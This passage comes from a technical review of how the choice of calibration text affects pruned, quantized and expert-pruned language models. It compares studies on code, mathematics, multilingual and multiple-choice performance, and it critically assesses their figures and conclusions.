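| Wikipedia | 56.4% | 82.0% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Mixture with more code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Mixture with more mathematics | 59.6% | 85.7% | 23.5% | 45.1% |

The calibration text makes little difference in the commonsense column but a large one in the code column, where the model calibrated on C4 has lost almost all its ability to write working programs and the one calibrated on the equal mixture keeps about half. Part of this contrast comes from the kind of test. Guessing earns half the marks on two-option questions but none on programming tasks, where getting one important token wrong makes the program fail.

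The last three rows show the trade-off that the weighted sum in the previous section predicts. Moving from the equal mixture to the one with more code gains 7 points on code and loses 16 on mathematics. Moving instead to the one with more mathematics gains 7 points on mathematics and loses 29 on code. General and commonsense ability barely change. Any choice among these three mixtures favours either programmers or people with mathematics problems, and a commonsense test would not reveal this.

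Even with a broader set of tests, averaging the results can hide differences between calibration sets. With Wanda at the same sparsity, C4, Wikipedia and two mathematics collections all gave total retention between 34.0% and 34.9%. But they differed by about 7 points on general ability, 7 on code and 6 on mathematics, and these gains and losses cancelled out in the total.

Xu and colleagues tried 15 sources and found none that was best for every ability. They also looked for properties of the text that might explain this. Sources with more repeated phrases were associated with poorer general ability, strongly so with Wanda (a correlation of −0.79). There were hints that text that is harder for the model to predict helps general ability and hurts code and mathematics, but this pattern was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested.

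These results come from very heavy pruning (60% sparsity), and the effects would be milder in a model people actually use. But the ranking also held on a model with 70 billion weights at the same sparsity, where the equal mixture scored 5.8 points higher with SparseGPT and 2.2 points higher with Wanda than the best single source that Xu and colleagues list.

How much a null result shows also depends on which abilities were tested. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed 7 or 11 of the 32 layers in each of three 8-billion-weight models, then used calibration text to fit a single matrix to replace the missing layers. Switching that text from C4 to WikiText-2 changed average accuracy by at most 1.09 points. The largest change was an improvement, from 52.1% to 53.2%, in a model that had scored 63.9% before pruning.

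This is good evidence that heavy damage does not always make a method sensitive to its calibration text. Yun and colleagues conclude that engineers can use whichever suitable corpus is easiest to get, but their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. They compared two collections of well-formed English prose and reported accuracy as an average over nine commonsense tests. On this kind of measure, Xu and colleagues found a spread of only 2.85 points between models whose code retention differed by 51.9. It is still unknown whether the fitted matrix works equally well for code after calibration on Wikipedia.

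### Narrow text at 4 bits

If the text can prevent only as much damage as compression causes, it should never matter much at 4 bits. Two studies found otherwise.

*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (He, Yin and colleagues) compares WikiText with sets of commonsense, mathematics or code questions as calibration data for quantizing Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. Compared with WikiText, questions on the tested subject raised scores in every case, by 5.4 to 7.1 points in mathematics and 4.4 to 8.8 in code. Scores for other abilities usually fell. With AWQ on Qwen, for instance, the mathematics questions raised the mathematics score from 47.3% to 54.4% but lowered the code score from 62.1% to 57.2%.

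These gains are far larger than the near-zero effects that Jiang and colleagues measured at 4 bits. The choice of tests could explain some of the difference. Their ten tests include no code writing and no mathematics problems that need a written solution, and small errors have more chances to spoil a long answer than a short one.

Some of He and colleagues' figures are hard to believe. Qwen scored 34.0% on code when quantized with GPTQ and 62.1% with AWQ, though both versions were calibrated on WikiText. The GPTQ version's code score fell from 57.7% with 16 calibration samples to 34.0% with 128, although more text of the same kind should not lower it by 24 points. For Llama with GPTQ, the mathematics and code scores for English C4 text in one experiment match those for WikiText in another to two decimal places. The direction of the effect is plausible and agrees with what Xu and colleagues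 found for pruning, but its size at 4 bits needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

In *UNICOMP*, a broad comparison of compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) built a calibration set from equal numbers of training questions from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (science exams). They tried it on pruned and quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

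After SparseGPT pruned half of Llama's weights, the model solved 36.9% of the GSM8K problems when the calibration data was the default text and 55.0% when it was the reasoning questions, compared with 76.8% before pruning. Switching from the default text to the reasoning questions also raised the pruned model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 48.3% to 56.9%. It lowered the score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, by less than a point.

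Calibrating the 4-bit AWQ models on the same questions helped little and lowered some scores substantially. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 73.3% to 77.9%, but Qwen's fell from 86.6% to 84.5%, so these results don't clearly support the consistent gains that He and colleagues found. On HellaSwag, Qwen fell from 79.55% to 54.57% and Llama lost 6.6 points. Qwen's ARC-Challenge score also fell, from 54.4% to 42.5%, even though the calibration set contained ARC-Challenge questions.

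HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so an unlucky choice of test questions can't explain a 25-point drop. But the error bars that von Rad and colleagues give for their main results cover only variation from the choice of questions. They don't show how often a new calibration sample would cause the same drop, or why Qwen's score fell so much more than Llama's. The result is also surprising because AWQ was less sensitive to calibration data than GPTQ in the earlier comparisons.

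Still, it exposes a gap in the argument that the calibration text can't matter when compression does little harm. With the default text, the 4-bit Qwen had lost less than one point on HellaSwag, so a better text could have gained at most that one point, while a worse one could lose far more. AWQ protects some channels at the expense of others, and a calibration set of only mathematics and science questions gives it no information about which channels matter for ordinary prose. Jiang and colleagues' mixture also included generic text, which may be why it did no harm at 4 bits.

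This suggests that, for a 4-bit model, avoiding a narrow calibration set is more important than finding the best broad one. Someone who carefully picks text for a single purpose may do worse than someone who accepts the default.

### Does the text need the right topic, format or answers?

The 2-bit gains in Jiang and colleagues' study were mostly on the kinds of questions they had put into the calibration set. Across five models, SignRound V2 gained 3.86 points on the three tests they had singled out as fragile (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). On five tests with no related text in the mixture, the gain was 0.20 points, indistinguishable from zero. Llama-2-7B gained 5.05 points on the first group and lost 1.19 on the second. The reported average gain of 1.83 points therefore combines a sizeable improvement on some tests with roughly none on the rest.

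The wrong-answer control described in the previous section kept 90% of the gain, which counts against the idea that the models were picking up answers. When Jiang and colleagues marked no answer at all, the average gain on the five models fell from 1.60 points to 0.88, or 55% of the original.

Having some answer marked therefore seems to matter more than having the right one marked, perhaps because a question followed by a choice puts the model into the state it will be in during the test. If so, the format matters more than the factual content. But the wrong-answer control is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the model was still given the correct answer among the options for every multiple-choice question. Jiang and colleagues changed which answer was marked correct and left nearly all of the content in place.

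Their other experiments help separate format from topic. In one run, they added questions from two science tests, ARC and OpenBookQA, to generic text. In another, they added the same number of documents of MMLU's own training questions. The science questions raised MMLU scores by 1.5 points more than MMLU's own questions did, and they did so on all five models. A close match in topic was therefore not necessary. Scientific prose, which shares subject matter with many exam questions but is written quite differently, scored 2.55 points below the full mixture. The mixture beat generic text by less than 2 points, so the prose apparently did no better than generic text.

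Question-and-answer items chosen at random, without regard to which tests were fragile, gained 1.46 points on six models, compared with 1.93 for the full mixture. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including some questions and answers, and less from which ones are chosen. But the random items were less reliable, improving 18 of 24 combinations of model and random seed, while the full mixture improved all 24.

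He and colleagues also varied the format of one set of commonsense questions. Adding worked reasoning to the answers gave the best results with every method they tried. With AWQ on Qwen, it raised mathematics scores from 47.3% with ordinary text to 51.8%, although the questions weren't about mathematics. The doubts about their figures apply here too, but the result fits the idea that calibration data needs to resemble the kind of text the model will later produce.

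An engineer who wants a 2-bit model to keep answering medical questions would therefore probably do better to calibrate on medical questions and answers than on a medical textbook, and a few wrong answers in the set would do little harm. None of these studies tested this on medicine, and the format may matter less for tasks that look nothing like an exam. Jiang and colleagues found no clear evidence that their gains carry over to more distant tasks.

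Some of the gain may also come from calibrating on test questions. Jiang and colleagues took their calibration questions from the training portion of each dataset, but they still found matches with the test questions. Some of the matches were generic phrases, and they had not established how many were true duplicates or how removing them would change the scores. The wrong-answer control can't settle this, because a model calibrated on a test question with the wrong option marked has still processed that question.

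For pruning, there is better evidence that the gap isn't just due to overlap between the calibration data and the tests. Xu and colleagues retested their models on a second group of benchmarks that shared no task with either the calibration data or the original tests. At 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 44.4% of its original performance on these benchmarks when calibrated on C4 and 64.4% when calibrated on the equal mixture. This gap was slightly larger than the one on the first group.

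## What happens to languages the data leaves out?

The studies in the previous section tested compressed models almost entirely in English. People also use these models in Korean, Arabic and Swahili, but the usual calibration text contains practically none of those languages.

Languages are harder to cover than subjects. An English mathematics problem and an English news article share most of their common words, but a Korean article shares few tokens with either. The model's first layer therefore receives a largely different set of vectors for Korean, which English calibration text represents poorly. The usual calibration sample is also too small for the number of languages. The multilingual version of C4 covers 112, so a sample of 128 passages could include only about one from each.

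The people affected often have no alternative to a compressed model. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* that places where people speak poorly served languages are often also short of computing power, a problem researchers call the low-resource double bind.

### Harm without any calibration text

Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compressed four multilingual models with 8 to 103 billion weights. On automatic tests, the simplest 4-bit version of the largest model lost 0.7% of its score in European languages written in the Latin alphabet and 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Scores tended to fall more in languages with less text on the web. Across nine languages, the amount of web text accounted for 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% at 4 bits.

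Marchisio and colleagues used 128 English samples for every compression method that needed calibration data. They never varied the language of those samples, so their study doesn't show how much the use of English contributed to the losses in other languages. An 8-billion-weight model that they compressed to 4 bits without any calibration text also lost more in languages with other scripts (3.7%) than in Latin-script ones (3.0%).

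*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) counts "silenced" tokens, which a model can no longer choose as its most probable next token after plain rounding. In a multilingual Qwen model, 3,827 of the silenced tokens belonged to an identifiable script, and only 266 of those were Latin. Korean lost 964, Chinese 603 and Thai 578. Tokens that are rare in training have short vectors that lie close together in the model's output table, so a small rounding error can prevent one from ever scoring highest. This harm begins with the training data and involves no calibration text.

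Marchisio and colleagues are best known for a different finding, that automatic tests understate the damage. Japanese scores fell by 1.7% on those tests and by 16.0% in human evaluation, but the two percentages are on different scales. The 16.0% drop means that Japanese speakers preferred the compressed model's answer in about 42% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. With 150 prompts per language, 42% is only about two standard errors below 50%. The average over French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean was just under 45%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

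Human evaluators noticed damage that the tests missed, but they didn't confirm that non-Latin scripts suffer most. On the same prompts, they marked the compressed model down by 10.6% in French and Spanish and by 10.3% in Japanese and Korean.

### Changing the language of the text

Chimoto and colleagues did vary the language of the calibration data. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using eight calibration sets for Llama. One was the usual English text, and four were machine translations of it into French, Swahili, Chinese and isiXhosa, a South African language. The other three were multilingual samples of web text: one balanced across ten languages, one balanced across 112, and one not balanced. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in the same ten languages. The table shows some of the results for Llama.

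| Version of the model | English | Swahili | isiXhosa | Sotho | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.3 | 6.5 | 69.3 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 8.3 | 7.8 | 84.2 | 23.3 | 19.6 |
| GPTQ, English text | 8.3 | 8.7 | 89.3 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| GPTQ, Swahili text | 9.3 | 9.6 | 95.6 | 35.1 | 24.9 |
| GPTQ, isiXhosa text | 8.6 | 7.8 | 79.8 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| GPTQ, 112 languages | 8.2 | 7.6 | 82.6 | 24.7 | 19.3 |
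| GPTQ, ten languages | 8.2 | 7.2 | 77.4 | 20.7 | 18.1 |

Replacing English text with the ten-language mixture lowered the average by 3.52 points. A third of that drop came from isiXhosa, because Llama predicts isiXhosa so badly that its score dominates the average. The largest proportional improvements were in Sotho (27%) and Hausa (25%).

With the mixture, English perplexity fell slightly, from 8.30 to 8.18, although only a tenth of the examples were in English. On Qwen, English perplexity rose from 7.32 to 7.42, while all nine other languages improved. The trade-off between code and mathematics in the previous section was much steeper, although that came from heavy pruning.

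Compared with plain rounding, which uses no calibration data, the usual practice of running GPTQ with English text left performance in English almost unchanged and made it worse in each of the other nine languages. This happened because GPTQ had fitted its corrections to English. Plain rounding would therefore have been a better way to compress Llama for Hausa speakers.

AWQ's average fell only from 14.88 with English text to 14.64 with text from 112 languages, and the best single-language set, isiXhosa, gave 14.53. All three are lower than the full-precision model's 15.8, which is odd because rounding a model's weights shouldn't normally improve its text prediction. Comparisons between AWQ versions may still be sound, but it would be unwise to conclude that AWQ does no harm to performance in these languages.

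The language of the calibration text also made little difference in two other tests. With Any4, a newer 4-bit method, Qwen's average was 30.88 with English text and 30.85 with the ten-language mixture. When Chimoto and colleagues switched AWQ's calibration text from English to Swahili, the Swahili results of BLOOMZ, a model trained on 46 languages, changed by less than 1%. The evidence for large gains is therefore limited to GPTQ, and comes mostly from GPTQ on Llama.

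### Is it the language or the sample?

Some of the 3.52 points may have little to do with language. The English calibration text came from ordinary web pages, while the test text came from Wikipedia. When Chimoto and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on English Wikipedia articles alone, Llama's ten-language average fell from 21.6 to 19.4. A set that apparently contained only computer code gave 19.3, the same as the sample from 112 languages. The usual English web text may be a poor sample for calibrating Llama with GPTQ, one that many other texts would improve on.

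The results for mixtures were also erratic. Code alone gave an average of 19.3 and the ten-language mixture gave 18.1, but combining them gave 20.2, worse than either. Adding mathematics to that combination lowered the average to 17.9. This pattern has no obvious linguistic explanation. Each average seems to come from a single calibration sample, and given how much luck mattered in the English experiments, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

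Chimoto and colleagues held the token budget fixed so that only the language would vary. But they found that the multilingual examples contained more tokens on average, so those sets may have had somewhat more usable text. The ten-language mixture also had the advantage of containing exactly the languages in the test.

The 112-language sample is more informative about languages that a calibration set leaves out. If the draw was even, the ten test languages made up about 9% of the sample, yet it achieved roughly two-thirds of the gain from the ten-language mixture. A broad set seems to help even languages that barely appear in it, though the result with code suggests that the variety doesn't have to come from including many languages.

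### When adding a language backfires

Calibrating with Swahili text made Llama worse at Swahili. Perplexity on Swahili articles (lower is better) was 9.6 with the Swahili set, 8.7 with the English set and 7.8 with plain rounding. The isiXhosa set, which contained no Swahili, also gave 7.8.

The failure recurred with articles from Swahili Wikipedia, which raised the ten-language average to 25.9, so bad translation doesn't explain it. The failure was milder on web text. When Chimoto and colleagues used native Swahili web pages for both calibration and testing, Swahili perplexity fell from 16.3 to 15.3, but calibrating on French pages lowered it further, to 14.0. Qwen didn't have this problem, and its Swahili perplexity was lower with the Swahili set than in any other GPTQ version.

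Chimoto and colleagues suggest that Swahili calibration text produced too narrow a range of activations. In Llama's last layer, activations reached about 7.5 on that text but exceeded 8 on most of the test languages, and the researchers think the compressed model cut off values outside the calibration range. This explanation doesn't fit the method well, because they stored only the weights in 4 bits and left the activations at 16, so no activations should have been cut off.

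More likely, GPTQ fitted its corrections to patterns peculiar to a narrow sample. Adding computer code to the Swahili calibration set lowered Swahili perplexity from 9.6 to 7.5 and the ten-language average from 24.9 to 19.9, which supports this explanation. It is still unclear why Swahili would be a narrower sample than isiXhosa for this model.

Calibration text in one language can also help related languages. IsiXhosa, Zulu and Sotho are all Bantu languages, and with AWQ the isiXhosa set lowered perplexity by 3.4% in isiXhosa, 3.8% in Zulu and 2.6% in Sotho, compared with the English set. Most other languages improved by about 1% or less. With GPTQ the reductions were larger, between 10% and 12% in all three, and Chimoto and colleagues take this as further evidence of transfer within the family. However, perplexity also fell by 10% in Hausa, which isn't a Bantu language. With GPTQ, the isiXhosa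 set may have been a better sample in general, regardless of language family.

### What perplexity can't show

Nearly all of these results are perplexities, which are hard to compare across languages. At full precision, Qwen2.5-3B has a perplexity of 4.5 on Hindi and 13.7 on English, but it is not three times better at Hindi. Models tend to split Hindi words into many small pieces, and once a word has begun, the remaining pieces are easy to guess. A change in perplexity within one language is more informative, but it is still unclear what users would notice.

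Chimoto and colleagues also tested the GPTQ versions of Llama on three multilingual benchmarks. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in XStoryCloze, it picks the right ending to a short story. Global MMLU is a translated version of the MMLU exam. The scores are percentages with standard errors.

| Calibration text | Perplexity | XNLI | XStoryCloze | Global MMLU |
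|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.6 | 45.51 ± 0.45 | 64.97 ± 0.61 | 48.90 ± 1.07 |
| Swahili | 24.9 | 46.19 ± 0.45 | 62.99 ± 0.62 | 44.30 ± 1.07 |
| 112 languages | 19.3 | 45.54 ± 0.45 | 65.56 ± 0.61 | 50.45 ± 1.08 |
| Ten languages | 18.1 | 45.49 ± 0.45 | 65.82 ± 0.61 | 50.20 ± 1.09 |

The ten-language mixture had much better perplexity than the other sets, but it beat English text by about one standard error on two tests and did not beat it on the third. The Swahili set had the worst perplexity but the highest XNLI score. Chimoto and colleagues say that lower perplexity "reliably corresponds" to higher accuracy, but their rank correlations range from −0.14 to −0.70. Each correlation is based on only eight calibration sets, so even −0.70 could be chance.

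The harm from a bad calibration set is easier to see than the benefit from a good one. Swahili calibration lowered the average Global MMLU score by 4.6 points, mostly because the French score fell from 57.5% to 44.0%. It brought no measurable gain on the Swahili questions, where the model scored 37.75% with either Swahili or English calibration.

Pruning shows the same gap between perplexity and ability. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that calibrating on the language a model will be used in preserves its perplexity in that language, but doesn't reliably preserve its knowledge or reasoning there. By November 2025 they had retitled the paper *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning*. In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov found that even moderate pruning substantially harms multilingual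 performance, and responded by changing Wanda to account for how activations vary between languages.

The gap is widest in *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026), which compressed two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to 3 bits using GPTQ calibrated on 128 English web passages. Qwen's perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value on English, 1.64 times on French and 4.37 times on Arabic. Thomas attributes the disparity to the English text but tried no other calibration text, so some of the disparity may come from the training data, as it does under plain rounding.

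On Global MMLU, Qwen kept 42% of its original margin over guessing in English, 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean. The raw losses were similar, at 22.9 points in English, 21.4 in Japanese and 21.9 in Korean. But guessing earns 25% on this exam, and Korean had fallen to 28.1%, so it had little left to lose. Perplexity correctly showed greater damage in Japanese and Korean, but it didn't show that English had also lost more than half its margin.

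Thomas then tried to repair the damage with a small correction for each language, trained on 256 text samples in that language. Averaged over the eight other languages, this reversed 69% of the damage to Llama's perplexity but only 17% of its loss in accuracy. The figures for Qwen were 63% and 28%. Applying the correction to only the lower half of Llama's layers improved perplexity further but reduced the share of lost accuracy recovered to 9.5%. A publisher who used perplexity to choose between the two repairs would have picked the one with the worse exam scores.

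The correction was trained directly to improve the prediction of web text, which makes this result less surprising. Thomas's explanation is that Llama's worst errors occur in its early and middle layers. A small correction can't repair the corrupted results that later layers build on, but it can still make the next word easier to predict.

### Does adding a language protect its speakers?

For many people who run models at home, the language of the calibration text may hardly matter. In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) translated the text that bartowski uses for importance matrices into Norwegian and Malayalam, and made GGUF files of Llama 3.3 70B at nominal sizes of 4, 3 and 2 bits. They tested every file in English and Norwegian. The Norwegian matrix didn't significantly improve performance in Norwegian,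 and the Malayalam one didn't significantly harm performance in either test language.

One would expect this result from a method that uses only the size of each input, applied to a large model that lost little ability even when compressed to the smallest size. It doesn't support a title as broad as Borgersen and Goodwin's. Norwegian is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet, and they didn't test the files in Malayalam, the language of the three where an English matrix seemed most likely to do harm.

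With GPTQ on a small model, adding languages to the calibration data is probably worthwhile, since it takes little effort and barely affected English in these experiments. But a publisher who wants to serve Swahili speakers should include Swahili in a broad mixture instead of using it alone, and should compare the result with plain rounding. Neither step can undo harm caused by too little Swahili in the training data.

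Lower perplexity isn't enough to show that speakers are better off. A more useful check would be to give speakers answers from models calibrated on different languages and ask which they prefer. None of the comparisons of calibration languages described here did that or measured whether the models still refused harmful requests in each language. Borgersen and Goodwin acknowledge that native speakers might find the version calibrated on Norwegian more natural, even though its test scores were no better.

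## What happens when whole experts are removed?

Unlike quantization, expert pruning deletes entire sub-networks from a mixture-of-experts model and leaves the rest untouched. An ability that depended on the deleted experts can therefore disappear almost completely while others hardly change. The calibration text largely determines which experts the program deletes.

### How a model chooses its experts

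In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router decides which experts process a token. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B discussed below has 48 such layers with 128 experts each. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's activation vector, picks the eight highest and converts their scores into weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ gⱼ(x) fⱼ(x)

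where x is the incoming vector, fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j and gⱼ(x) is its router weight. The sum covers only the chosen experts.

Running eight experts per token instead of all 128 saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the 128. *AIMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing half the experts cuts the memory needed to load Qwen3-30B from 57 to 30 gigabytes. When the router would have chosen a deleted expert, it usually picks the highest-ranked one remaining, which may have learned to do something quite different.

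### Scoring an expert

The simplest score counts how often the router chooses each expert on the calibration text. Another, expert activation norm (EAN), adds up the sizes of each expert's outputs. Both are totals, so an expert that the router rarely chooses gets a low score even if it matters greatly for the few tokens it processes.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, use an average instead. Their score for expert j is

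Sⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ gⱼ(x)‖fⱼ(x)‖

where the sum covers the nⱼ calibration tokens for which the router chose that expert. Each term is the router weight times the size of the output, which is roughly how much the expert contributed to the layer's output for that token. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest averages in each layer.

Averaging protects rare specialists only if the calibration text includes their specialty. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens of prose, the router sends 200 tokens to a general expert, with an average contribution of 0.5. It sends 10 to a chemistry expert, with an average of 2, and 20 to a code expert, with an average of 0.2. Pruning by count would delete the chemistry expert first, while REAP would keep it and delete the code expert. On programs, the router might send the code expert 300 of every 1,000 tokens, with an average contribution of 2, but calibrating on prose can't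 measure this.

### Code after calibration on web pages

The clearest comparison of calibration texts for REAP is in the appendix of a paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposes a score that needs no calibration data. They pruned Qwen3-30B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B using C4, CodeAlpaca (a set of programming instructions with answers), or a mixture of the two. Each set had about 4.2 million tokens, 16 times the usual amount for quantization. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for ERNIE with half its experts removed and Qwen3 with a quarter removed.

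| Calibration text | ERNIE: code | ERNIE: writing | ERNIE: multiple choice | Qwen3: code | Qwen3: writing | Qwen3: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.557 | 0.479 | 0.721 | 0.619 | 0.644 | 0.737 |
| C4 | 0.012 | 0.199 | 0.592 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.725 |
| One-quarter code, rest C4 | 0.301 | 0.236 | 0.598 | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.740 |
| Half code, half C4 | 0.434 | 0.218 | 0.586 | 0.625 | 0.591 | 0.738 |
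| Code | 0.457 | 0.204 | 0.577 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 0.706 |

The pruned ERNIE could write almost no working programs when calibrated on C4, but it kept about four-fifths of its original coding score when calibrated on code. Calibrating on code instead of C4 lowered its multiple-choice score by 1.5 points and made no measurable difference to its writing score, which fell by at least half whichever text was used. Another model graded the writing on only 146 prompts, so the differences in writing score between the pruned versions may be chance.

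Calibrating on C4 hurt ERNIE's coding more than choosing experts at random. Deleting half the experts at random left a code score of 0.116, nearly ten times the score with C4. One likely reason is that C4's creators tried to filter out code by dropping every page that contained a curly bracket. C4 therefore gives REAP little evidence about which experts matter for programming, and it apparently made ERNIE's code experts look less useful than average. Random deletion did not beat C4 on Qwen3.

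Qwen3 was far less affected than ERNIE by losing a quarter of its experts, and its code score stayed between 0.589 and 0.625 with all four calibration texts. When Liu and colleagues removed half of Qwen3's experts, the score was 0.046 with C4 and 0.590 with code, an even wider gap than ERNIE's. ERNIE had already fallen to 0.126 with C4 when only a quarter of its experts were removed, so a level of pruning that is safe for one model can badly damage another.

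The rule for scoring experts matters as well. With C4 as the calibration data and a quarter of Qwen3's experts removed, the model scored 0.589 in code under REAP and zero under EAN. The EAN version still scored 0.736 in multiple choice, against 0.737 for the original, and 0.626 in writing, against 0.644. Someone who tested only those two abilities would have concluded that pruning had done almost no harm.

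### Why a mixture works so well

On ERNIE, replacing half the code with C4 lowered the code score by only 0.023. REAP's formula may explain the small drop. An expert's score on a mixture is the average of its scores on the two sources, weighted by how often the router chose it on each. The code expert in the example above scores 2 on code alone and 0.2 on prose alone. On an even mixture it scores (20 × 0.2 + 300 × 2) / 320, or about 1.9, because nearly all its calls come from the code. When only a quarter of the mixture is code, it still scores 1.7. If the score were simply a count of how often the router chose the expert, halving the code would nearly halve it.

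This reasoning has limits, because every other expert's score changes too, and only a limited number of experts are kept. When code made up a quarter of the calibration data, ERNIE's code score was 0.501 with a quarter of the experts removed and 0.301 with half removed.

For Qwen3, the even mixture beat C4 on all three abilities at both levels of pruning, so choosing pure C4 hurt programmers without helping anyone else. There was more of a trade-off for ERNIE with half its experts removed. Reducing code from half of the calibration data to a quarter raised the writing score by 0.018 and the multiple-choice score by 0.012, but lowered the code score by 0.133.

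The subject of the calibration text may not explain the whole difference, because CodeAlpaca's instructions and answers also differ in format from C4's web pages. With half its experts removed, Qwen3 scored 0.226 on writing when calibrated on C4 alone and 0.285 when calibrated on CodeAlpaca alone. Programming examples are unlikely to contain much that helps with stories, so the instruction format may have helped.

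Lasby and colleagues found the same collapse in code after C4 calibration, with several pruned models scoring zero. Their better results depend on calibration text that matches the task. They describe REAP as "near-lossless" on code for Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights. With half the experts removed, the model's code score fell only from 0.631 to 0.624, but its multiple-choice average fell from 0.780 to 0.643. Its score for using tools over several turns fell from 0.355 to 0.164, even though their calibration data for models of this size included function calls.

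Lasby and colleagues' results for smaller models are also easy to misread. A single row lists code, writing and mathematics scores for Qwen3-30B, but the researchers calibrated on a different dataset for each ability, so the scores come from several pruned models. When they calibrated one model on the combined datasets, its scores were lower.

### How far the set of deleted experts changes

When a new calibration text changes which experts are removed, benchmark scores don't show whether the change involves a few crucial experts or a large part of the selection. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) counts the changes. It uses MoNE, which scores an expert by how often the router chooses it and how much its outputs vary. When the router picks a removed expert, MoNE substitutes that expert's average output on the calibration text.

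Ali and colleagues pruned three models with 64 experts per layer, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight. When they removed half the experts, switching the calibration data from Zyda-2, a general corpus, to math problems from the GSM8K training set changed 30% to 35% of the deleted experts. Two separate samples of Zyda-2 changed only 4% to 6%. Two random selections would differ by 50%, so switching to math produced well over half the difference expected by chance. The Zyda-2 samples were larger than the GSM8K sample, but after the researchers cut them to the same number of tokens, changing the subject still changed five to six times as many deleted experts as drawing a new sample.

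They suggest that mathematics problems concentrate tokens on fewer experts. MoNE's score includes frequency, so it deletes the experts that these problems leave idle.

The effect on GSM8K itself was large even when they removed only a quarter of the experts:

| Model | Original | Calibrated on general text | Calibrated on GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 45.5% | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.5% | 24.6% | 37.8% |
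| Moonlight | 73.8% | 32.6% | 73.8% |

The versions calibrated on general text still kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy. But GSM8K's training problems are about as close a match as anyone could find, so a user whose sample matches their future work less closely will probably benefit less.

The calibration text also affects the averages that replace deleted experts in this method. Ali and colleagues separated the two effects by choosing OLMoE's experts with one text and computing the averages with another. With general text for both, the model averaged 49.1% on nine general tests. Choosing the experts with mathematics problems but keeping the general averages raised this to 51.7%, while using mathematics for both gave 48.9%. The best text for choosing experts was therefore not the best for computing the averages. However, DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost multiple-choice accuracy when they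 calibrated it entirely on GSM8K's mathematics problems, so mathematics isn't a good choice in general.

### Two general corpora, two different models

Two corpora that are both called "general" can also produce very different models. Ali and colleagues removed half the experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, once using C4 as the calibration data and once using Zyda-2. They deleted 832 experts each time, and 86.2% of these were the same, so about 115 differed. The C4 version scored 22.95% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the Zyda-2 version scored 40.98%. An engineer who compared only the lists of deleted experts would have expected two similar models.

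The different experts may not account for all 18 points, because the replacement averages also came from different texts. A model can also retain knowledge while scoring near chance. In a related test, a version of Moonlight with half its experts removed answered "A" to 93% of MMLU questions. Correcting for its bias toward certain letters raised its score from 28.7% to 37.7%. The C4 version of DeepSeek may also retain more knowledge than its score reflects, but users would still get poor answers to exam questions.

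### Images without charts

The same problem arises with different kinds of images in models that process both images and text. Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, calibrated on 1,000 examples from ShareGPT4V, a dataset of general images with descriptions. To test whether the results would carry over to charts, Kim ranked the experts again using ChartNet, a chart dataset, and compared the two rankings.

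When Kim used all the image tokens, the correlation between the rankings was about zero, so the experts that mattered for general images didn't help predict which mattered for charts. Rankings based on the accompanying text had a correlation of about 0.5, but text can't simply replace images, because in some layers the text and image rankings barely agreed.

Kim's remedy uses the image tokens that receive the least attention from the text, which are mostly background. Expert rankings based on these tokens had a correlation of about 0.6 between the datasets. The method favors deleting experts used heavily on background and keeping those used heavily on text. The greater stability is useful, but it may partly reflect how similar backgrounds are, and it doesn't guarantee that the method keeps the experts needed to read an axis or a legend. The correlations compare rankings, so they don't measure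 how many chart questions a pruned model would get wrong.

### When general text is enough

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by looking for the set of experts that best reproduced each layer's output on the calibration text. For calibration, they compared C4, competition mathematics problems and a private, mostly Chinese corpus covering 26 subject areas.

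| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.5% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 40.8% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% | 50.3% |
| Private corpus | 40.5% | 61.1% | 50.8% |

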